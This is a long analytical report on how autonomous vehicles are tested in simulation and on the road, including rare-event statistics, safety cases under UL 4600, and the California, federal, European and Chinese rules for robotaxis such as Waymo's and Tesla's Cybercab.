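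Filling a track with robot cars is expensive, so the team tested Autoware in a real Lincoln surrounded by virtual traffic. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late to avoid it. The researchers sent the virtual cars' positions straight to the planner, so the setup tested Autoware's decisions and the Lincoln's real braking but not Autoware's perception. They could have added the virtual cars to the camera images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested that kind of mix of real and virtual input on a small-scale vehicle and found that it made perception more realistic than simulation alone, without sacrificing safety.

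### The cost of rarity

All these methods can find a failure, but estimating how often it would happen is harder. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of random trials needed:

trials ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

Here p is the probability of failure and ε is the acceptable relative error. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10 per cent, the formula gives 100 million trials, which would produce about 100 failures. At 30 seconds each, the trials would amount to 95 years of simulated driving. Even then, the estimate would be off by more than 10 per cent about a third of the time, because ε is one standard deviation.

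Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Each simulated drive gets a weight:

weight = probability of the drive in real traffic ÷ its probability in the simulator

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed drives ÷ number of drives

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one drive in 10,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. If the car never fails in any other way, its failure rate is one in a million. Engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of all simulated drives. The car then fails in one drive in 200, so 20,000 drives produce about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the pedestrian's real frequency divided by the simulated one, which is 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 drives gives the original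 failure rate of one in a million. Simulating the pedestrian at the real frequency would take 5,000 times as many drives to reach the same precision.

Real gains are usually smaller, because nobody knows in advance which events will cause failures. O'Kelly and colleagues used software to find such events. It simulated ordinary motorway traffic, picked out the most dangerous runs, made similar traffic more common, and repeated the process. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

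Wrong weights can distort the estimate without any visible sign. If pedestrians near a school step out in one drive in 1,000, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the true failure rate there is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Errors can also multiply, because the weight of a drive in traffic is the product of the ratios at each step. If the assumed real-world probability is 10 per cent too low at each of 20 steps, the final weight is about an eighth of what it should be.

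A different error occurs when engineers make one danger common and neglect another. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states that, for an unbiased estimate, the altered traffic must still include everything that can happen in the original. Even then, the method is right on average but can be wrong in almost any single use. Suppose the car also fails with cyclists in one real drive in a million, but the altered simulator produces such a failure only once in 10 million drives. In 20,000 drives, engineers have a 99.8 per cent chance of never seeing it, in which case they will report about half the true failure rate. If they do see it once, its weight of 10 raises their estimate to about 250 times the true rate.

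*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes an alternative that doesn't need these weights. Engineers run a batch of simulations, keep those that came closest to a failure, and continue copies of them with new random events. If a tenth of the runs get past each of six stages, the failure rate is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs would give an error of 10 per cent. However, engineers need a good measure of how close a run came to failing, and some faults give no warning. For example, a car that drives smoothly past a school bus may look safe until a child appears.

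Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that Autoware crashes about 3,000 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulation would have estimated the crash rate to within 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles. The test therefore shows that the method can find faults, but is weak evidence that it can measure the crash rate of a car as safe as Waymo's.

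### Simulated people and simulated images

The estimates also depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. In the Michigan simulator, each vehicle sometimes ignores one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, to imitate an inattentive driver. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often such errors occur until the mix of crashes resembled local records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. This agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to match crash records. It also doesn't show how people would react to something absent from those records, such as a robotaxi that stops for no obvious reason.

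Waymo runs a public contest for simulated road users. According to *UniMM* (2025), each entry receives one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score depends on how well speeds, gaps and positions match real traffic. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that collisions and road departures typically count double. A high score does not guarantee sensible driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the simulated drivers with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than others that scored 0.725. Eight seconds is far too short to reproduce a slow jam like the one at Lake and Arguello.

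Unrealistic sensor data can also make simulated tests misleading. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real route and in two simulated versions of it. The system failed every run with an ordinary simulator's images but completed every run with images reconstructed from real ones. An engineer who had used only the ordinary simulator would have blamed the driving software for a fault in the images. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because software that passes with clean simulated images may fail in real glare.

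In the scenes researchers have checked, the best recent simulators lead to nearly the same driving behaviour as real sensor data. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a planner made the same decision to stop or go on real images and their simulated versions in 99 per cent of cases, and its planned positions four seconds ahead typically differed by 15 centimetres. *RealEngine* (2025) found a gap of about 1 per cent between driving scores from real and simulated sensor data. But a 1 per cent error can matter a great deal when engineers are looking for failures that happen once in a million drives, especially if the errors are concentrated in unusual scenes.

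Simulators draw on what their builders or training data supplied, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. Random traffic can produce surprising combinations, as the frozen car in the roundabout shows, but it will not produce a police traffic break unless somebody has included one or a model has learned it from video. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a column about Waymo's work-zone recall, argues that even situations covered in training can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs on the road to cause new failures. It concludes that companies should concentrate on turning each real failure into new tests, which is sensible but helps only after the first failure. Recalls alone make simulation look less useful than it is, because the public cannot count the failures it prevented.

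### How well simulation predicts the road

Few published studies compare simulated results with real driving. One of the most direct comes from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six versions of the company's driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in simulation and on the road for two faults, dangerous lane changes (correlation 0.88) and late braking (0.84).

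This is encouraging, but with only six versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. Xiaomi also ran the tests itself and presented these two faults as examples. A simulator can also rank versions correctly while getting the failure rate wrong. If it predicts one, two and three failures per million miles for versions that have 10, 20 and 30 on the road, the correlation is perfect. Such a simulator would help engineers choose the best version but not decide whether that version is safe enough.

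Luo and colleagues show how to use simulation without trusting it completely. They test some situations both on the road and in the simulator, test many more in the simulator alone, and use the paired results to correct the simulated average. If simulated results are plentiful and their correlation with road results is ρ, then:

road tests needed ÷ road tests needed without simulation ≈ 1 − ρ²

A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and road results cuts the number of road tests needed to 19 per cent of the original, while a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to 75 per cent. A useless simulator, with a correlation of zero, doesn't reduce the number of road tests, but it doesn't bias the estimate. The method suits averages such as typical following distance. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes is also critical but is not the aim of their work. Engineers would have few road results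 for those extremes to pair with the simulated ones.

### Testing again after every change

In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on each new release. A million 30-second scenarios amount to about 8,300 hours of driving, which 1,000 computers running at normal speed could finish overnight.

Engineers have to test the whole car, because an improvement in one component can cause a failure in another. Suppose the prediction software estimates a 30 per cent chance that a waiting pedestrian will step out, when the true chance is 10 per cent. Engineers set the planner to slow the car whenever the prediction exceeds 20 per cent, and the car passes its tests. A new version then correctly predicts 10 per cent. It scores better on every test of prediction, but the planner still uses the 20 per cent threshold, so the car no longer slows down. The school bus fault of August 2025 began in a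 similar way, when new predictions set off an old feature. O'Kelly and colleagues warn that flaws often arise where components meet.

A system that passes a test once may fail it the next time, since the software and the simulated traffic can vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues run each fixed case three times and count it as failed if any run ends in a collision. A fault that appears in one run in ten would still go undetected 73 per cent of the time.

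Developers still have to decide whether to deploy a release once they have all its test results. If it fixes 300 old failures and causes 40 new ones, there are fewer failures overall, but one of the new ones may be serious, such as one involving a school bus. Old tests also concentrate on the weaknesses of earlier software, so new software can pass them all and still fail in situations that earlier versions handled.

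### What a safety case must contain

A company has to combine all this evidence to decide whether to put the car on the road. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, sets out how to judge whether the argument is complete and well formed.

A safety case's overall claim might be that a self-driving taxi is acceptably safe in Austin, and a smaller claim under it might be that the car stays stopped for a loading school bus. The argument would explain how the car recognises the bus's signals, why no other duty takes priority, and what happens if a remote helper gives a wrong answer. The evidence would include track tests, simulations and records of real encounters. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, developers must produce some documents,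 such as a log of hazards, but may use any reasonable method to compile it.

Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote the standard, says it covers risk analysis, design, testing, the reliability of data and software tools, and how people other than drivers interact with the car, among other subjects. A safety case also has to cover the car's whole life, including maintenance and incidents, and how the car responds when conditions fall outside its operating domain.

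No list of hazards can include the unknown ones, and UL 4600 does not require developers to prove that theirs is complete. The standard lists many things to consider, and developers should add whatever else is relevant to their vehicle and where it operates. GlobalSpec reproduces the standard's statement that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Developers must also keep checking their assumptions after the car is on the road, using measurements called safety performance indicators. If the school bus argument assumes at most one violation in 100,000 encounters and the fleet records three in the first 10,000, the argument is probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Engineers then have to find out why and revise it. ISO 21448 also requires developers to search for unknown unsafe situations. Under both standards, some of that search takes place while the cars share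 the road with the public.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both meet it with cars that differ greatly in safety. Its defenders can answer that a fixed test would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to train for the test, whereas companies that must write a safety argument have to explain why their particular car is safe.

### Who judges the argument

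The company writing the safety case has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to sell rides. It chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the acceptable failure rate, and it can stop looking for failures once the results are good. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as the company's own, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. An employee may be honest and will probably understand the software better than an outsider, but would find it hard to delay a launch that the company had already announced.

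One remedy is for outsiders to test the cars. Liu and colleagues point out that no systematic programme does this and that developers' testing procedures are largely inaccessible. Their tests would not require a company to reveal how its software works, and the random traffic makes it harder to train the software for a particular test. A laboratory would still need a car or a working copy of its software, and would have to repeat the tests after each major release.

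Another remedy is to require safety cases by law. UL Standards & Engagement supports the proposed BUILD America 250 Act, which would require makers of driverless trucks to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as those without automation. The organisation promotes UL 4600 as a way to comply, so it has an interest in the bill. The law would set the minimum level of safety that the standard leaves open, but only for commercial vehicles that operate across state lines. An assessor would also have to examine the evidence and be able to reject weak arguments, because a company can fill in every section of a safety case without making a convincing argument.

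## What wider deployment would require

Anyone who can reject a weak safety case must also decide how long a company should wait while it builds a better one. Supporters of rapid expansion argue that driverless cars already injure fewer people than human drivers do, so delay leads to avoidable injuries. They add that most corner cases only waste time, and that engineers can repair the whole fleet at once when a serious fault appears.

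### Fewer injuries, and the price of waiting

Waymo's figures and the IIHS reanalysis both put the company's injury-crash rate about 80 per cent below the human rate. That record covers only Waymo's cars on surface streets in a few metropolitan areas, so it is weak evidence about freeways or Tesla. It also doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. A supporter could accept these limits and still reasonably want more Waymos on surface streets in similar cities. That approach would replace one decision about driverless cars with many smaller ones about particular companies and roads.

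*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the best-known estimate of how many more people could die if driverless cars were delayed. In one of its scenarios, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and people adopt them a decade faster. By 2070, the early start has saved 1.1 million lives and the late start 580,000.

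*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared introducing self-driving cars early with waiting, under 500 sets of assumptions. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, though in some cases the totals were comparable. In the short term, the early start saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*).

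The researchers assume in their model that the cars improve over time, and they expect faster improvement with more driving. If the long tail of corner cases is heavy, extra miles may bring less improvement than they expect. But delaying deployment would not help much either, unless tests and simulation could find the remaining faults without driving on public roads.

A more serious problem is that nobody could identify a car that was 10 per cent safer. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent takes nearly 9 billion miles, so a regulator who approved such a car might be approving one that was 10 per cent more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time was "probably somewhere in between" the two policies. (Kalra's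 husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

A similar backlash ended Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The alleged concealment did at least as much damage to Cruise as the crash. The company never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors closed the service.

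A short delay is a more useful test than a 20-year wait, which few critics of Waymo want. Suppose a regulator makes Waymo wait six months before doubling a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The extra cars would have driven about 104 million miles in that time, perhaps half of them with passengers. If each passenger mile had replaced a mile in a human-driven car, human drivers would have had about 196 injury crashes on those trips, while the Waymos would have had about 70, including crashes on their empty miles. The delay would cause about 126 more injury crashes, around ten of them serious. The true number would be lower if some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, but it would not be trivial. Anyone who asks for a delay should be able to say what it would achieve.

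### Who bears the risk

Most corner cases only waste time. Even in the San Francisco blackout, nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. But the harm a stopped car does depends on whom it blocks. Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* reports that in Austin, Waymos blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting, and one stopped inside the gate of a railway crossing. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said at the launch of a federal bill in July that such cars keep "diverting firefighters and paramedics away from critical emergency response duties", according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026).

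Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving car and the company earns the fare, but the risks also fall on people who never agreed to them, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, a road worker or a child getting off a school bus. Supporters can reply that people never agreed to the risks from human drivers either, and that bystanders benefit too, since Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

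That is a good answer for pedestrians in general but a poor one for a freeway road crew, because no published figures show that Waymos are safer than human drivers around closed lanes. A city also doesn't have to accept blocked ambulances in exchange for fewer injured pedestrians if the company could prevent both. People who are harmed may also find it hard to learn what happened. Bryant Walker Smith told a Senate committee in February that arbitration with developers is often slanted in the companies' favour and sometimes secret.

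### Whether repairs hold

Engineers can send a change to every car overnight, but they need longer to confirm that it works. In Waymo's two clearest tests of fleet-wide repair, cars kept passing school buses for about four months after the update meant to stop them, and they entered closed freeway lanes again within months of the June repair.

The best argument for expanding now is that a company can withdraw its cars as quickly as it can update them. Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day of the incidents in May, whereas no authority could order every careless human driver off the freeway. This makes early deployment much easier to defend, but it depends on someone noticing the fault and being willing to lose revenue while engineers prove the repair. Waymo refused to withdraw its cars in Austin during school bus hours. The case for expanding now is therefore strongest where somebody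 other than the company can see the failures and order a withdrawal.

### What cities and emergency crews need

Cities and emergency services most want the cars to respond correctly to police officers, firefighters and road crews. Waymo's two November recalls and California's freeway order show that the company's cars do not yet do so reliably. NHTSA summoned developers to meetings about the problem in July, and in August a spokesperson told the New York Times that the agency had met several of them, according to The Star. But the agency's letter set no performance standard, as Kara Fischer of the law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*. There is therefore no agreed level of reliability for developers to reach or for cities to hold them to.

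California has set more specific rules for when a driverless car makes a mistake. Since 1 July 2026, companies there have had to run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the car is doing. Officials beside the car must be able to reach the same staff through a voice link, and companies must give emergency crews access to any manual override.

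A prompt answer is probably the easiest of these to provide. Even during the blackout, a few dedicated staff could have answered every call from San Francisco's dispatchers. Moving the cars is harder. On 4 July, three days after the rule took effect, the stalled Waymos took two hours to clear, according to the city's emergency department. Answering the phone faster would not have got tow trucks through the traffic. The 30-second limit also does not help passengers. Elliot Slade pressed the help button while his Waymo drove through the freeway work zone, and says nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

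Companies also need to know which roads are closed. California's local emergency officials can now send an electronic order closing an area to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving it. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in that time, which is enough to leave a block where there is a fire, but a car stuck in traffic could not get out.

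The orders are meant for emergencies, so they would not normally cover a lane that a road crew closes for the night. A live feed from road agencies could fill much of that gap if crews reported each closure before putting out the cones. It would still not show a police traffic break that began seconds earlier, so the cars would have to recognise that themselves.

Nobody has yet shown that a large fleet can cope with a city-wide emergency. After the fireworks, Mayor Lurie asked the state to set standards for major events, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". The rule issued in response puts some pressure on companies to have enough staff for major disruptions, but it sets no minimum number of remote helpers or recovery crews. SFCTA is working with neighbouring Contra Costa County's transport authority on a federally funded plan for communication and coordination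 in major emergencies. SFCTA could test the plan by simulating a blackout with the companies' real staff on duty.

### Failures that injure nobody

Critics also want companies to disclose failures that cause no injuries. In March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and called the industry "deeply opaque" about its use of human operators. California's new rules make the industry somewhat more transparent. They require companies to report what happened on the road, instead of how often a human or the system switched off automated driving during tests.

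For each "vehicle immobilization", a company must report how long the car stood still, what the company tried before sending a person, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars stopped together. This is close to what San Francisco officials had asked for.

The definition is narrow, though. A stop counts only if the car is in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to collect it or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout ended without either, so they would not count, even if one of them had held up an ambulance for ten minutes. The queue of Waymos at Lake and Arguello might not count either, if the cars eventually moved off. The definition also leaves out cars that pass a school bus or enter a closed lane, because they never stop.

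California relies on the police to enforce moving violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* describes officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because the prevailing interpretation of California law allowed tickets only for a driver. Arizona and Texas let officers cite the registered owner instead. California now lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates the change to 1 July 2026.

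The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger. The notice has no set penalty. The California Assembly Transportation Committee noted that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report itself. A Teamsters official compared the notice to a "courtesy note". Koopman is less troubled by the missing fine, since a few hundred dollars means little to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he accepts that keeping count of the notices might be enough, and says "the point is what happens" afterwards.

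### Checks before limits are lifted

Until April, the California DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. It can now limit how many cars a company runs, or where, when, how fast or in what weather they drive, and it can require a person on board. The November order, one such restriction, took Waymo off California's freeways but left its surface-street service running. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the order will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions".

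Waymo supplies the data for that demonstration, so the order will show how closely the DMV examines a repair. The department could, for example, require the company to drive past real closures with a person at the wheel and publish the number of mistakes. If the cars handled 300 closures in a row correctly, their true failure rate would probably be below 1 per cent, by the rule of three. But a fleet that met 100 closures a night could still enter about one of them every night.

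For an ordinary car, California requires new entrants to submit a safety case and complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. By Waymo's benchmark, an average human driver would have an 83 per cent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The safety case matters far more, but its value depends on whether the state has the staff and expertise to reject a bad one.

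### Federal plans and the fight over state rules

NHTSA still does not approve driverless systems in advance. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency says it has begun work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. In late July it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE to support the standards, so finished standards are probably years away.

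Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, one of several proposals before Congress, would apply much of California's emergency system nationwide, with a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, orders to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and civil penalties for companies that ignore them. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support responders. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) links the bill to Waymo's recent trouble with emergency crews, traffic jams and construction zones.

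Other proposals would limit what states can do. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July for a voluntary national pilot programme that would override state laws, and for mandatory safety management and data sharing. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a draft SELF DRIVE Act that would override state restrictions and create a national crash database. Under the draft, states could not demand crash reports that the database already covered.

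Companies reasonably object to 50 sets of rules, and a good federal standard would also protect people in states with few requirements. But if Congress cancelled state powers before NHTSA had finished its standard, an order like California's in November might have no legal basis, and no federal rule would yet take its place. The proposed BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee has advanced, has a separate section on driverless trucks. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that campaigners were still fighting the new transport bill in mid-November.

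### The Cybercab investigation

The existing federal standards mostly concern equipment, and they are harder to apply to Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 cars to examine how Tesla certified the vehicle, including how far it relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

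A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. One concerns a standard that requires a foot control to operate the brakes. Another asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls for the certification and then removed them, which might break a separate rule against disabling safety equipment. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and marked the whole answer confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can order a public version.

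Unlike Tesla, Amazon's Zoox asked for an exemption. According to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026), Zoox had to withdraw its claims of full compliance and may deploy no more than 2,500 cars a year. Tesla's self-certification has no such limit. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, citing Reuters, quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, who sees no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab complies.

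Tesla can fairly say that a brake pedal is no use in a car without a driver, and NHTSA has proposed updating the brake standard. But a company that thinks a rule is out of date can apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. NHTSA has not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Even if Tesla wins the argument, that won't show how the car drives around a fire engine.

UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* describes a public 30-page Tesla guide for emergency crews. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, but crews can move it from its touchscreen after showing identification to a camera in the door pillar. They can do this only if the camera, screen and power supply still work.

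### Britain, Europe and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, and it suits corner cases better because an inspector can ask what a careful person would have done at a flooded road or behind a school bus. It is also harder to measure, since nobody has a crash rate for such drivers.

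The European Union requires approval before a manufacturer sells a car, and uses United Nations regulations for automated functions. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its reasoning at Tesla's request and that an EU-wide vote was due in October. The approval covers driver assistance, so a human still has to watch the road, and it doesn't allow Tesla to run driverless taxis in Europe.

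The EU currently allows 1,500 registrations a year per driverless car model, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). The same article says Tesla plans to build a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. Requiring approval in advance gives a regulator more control than the American system does, but outsiders learn little from it if the approval file isn't public.

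China has relied heavily on permits from individual cities, which let companies expand zone by zone. The malfunction that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan shows that local permission does not prevent a fault from affecting a whole fleet. American companies cite competition with China as a reason to move quickly. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told the Senate in February that if the United States did not lead, other nations, "particularly China", would shape the technology and its standards. His argument supports writing American standards soon, but it doesn't show that the cars are ready.

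### Adding cities or removing supervision

Waymo expands its already driverless service by adding cars, cities and types of road. Each step is fairly small and reversible. The company has to satisfy California about freeways, show that its cars obey officers and road crews, and have enough staff to respond when hundreds of cars stop at once. These are now bigger obstacles than showing fewer injuries on surface streets. In each new city, Waymo also has to train more police and fire departments and track more local closures.

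Tesla wants to remove the supervising human from cars that people already own. If a million owners each let their cars drive 250 miles a week unsupervised, Tesla's driverless mileage would rise from about half a million miles a week in October to 250 million. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would then occur about 25 times a week. The benefit could be just as large, since safer software would reach far more people than any taxi service does.

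Tesla could end supervision one city or one type of road at a time, and its taxis already serve as a trial. But Tesla cannot tell from FSD's record with human drivers how often the software would crash without them. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures, along with former employees' accounts of cars that hit a concrete wall or nearly struck children. Tesla would need a separate driverless record for the cars and roads involved, and a reliable way for those cars to detect when glare or fog had blinded their cameras.

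Private ownership also makes the practical conditions harder to meet. If a million cars were each in use for an hour a day, about 42,000 would be on the road at any given time, on average. At one remote helper for every 23 moving cars, roughly Waymo's ratio in February, Tesla would need about 1,800 helpers on duty. It would also need crews who could reach a stopped car anywhere in its operating domain, because the owner might be asleep in the back or at work 20 miles away.

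These questions could arise soon with Tesla's Cybercab. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of the year. The car has no steering wheel, so a buyer riding in one that stops in front of an ambulance will not be able to steer it out of the way.
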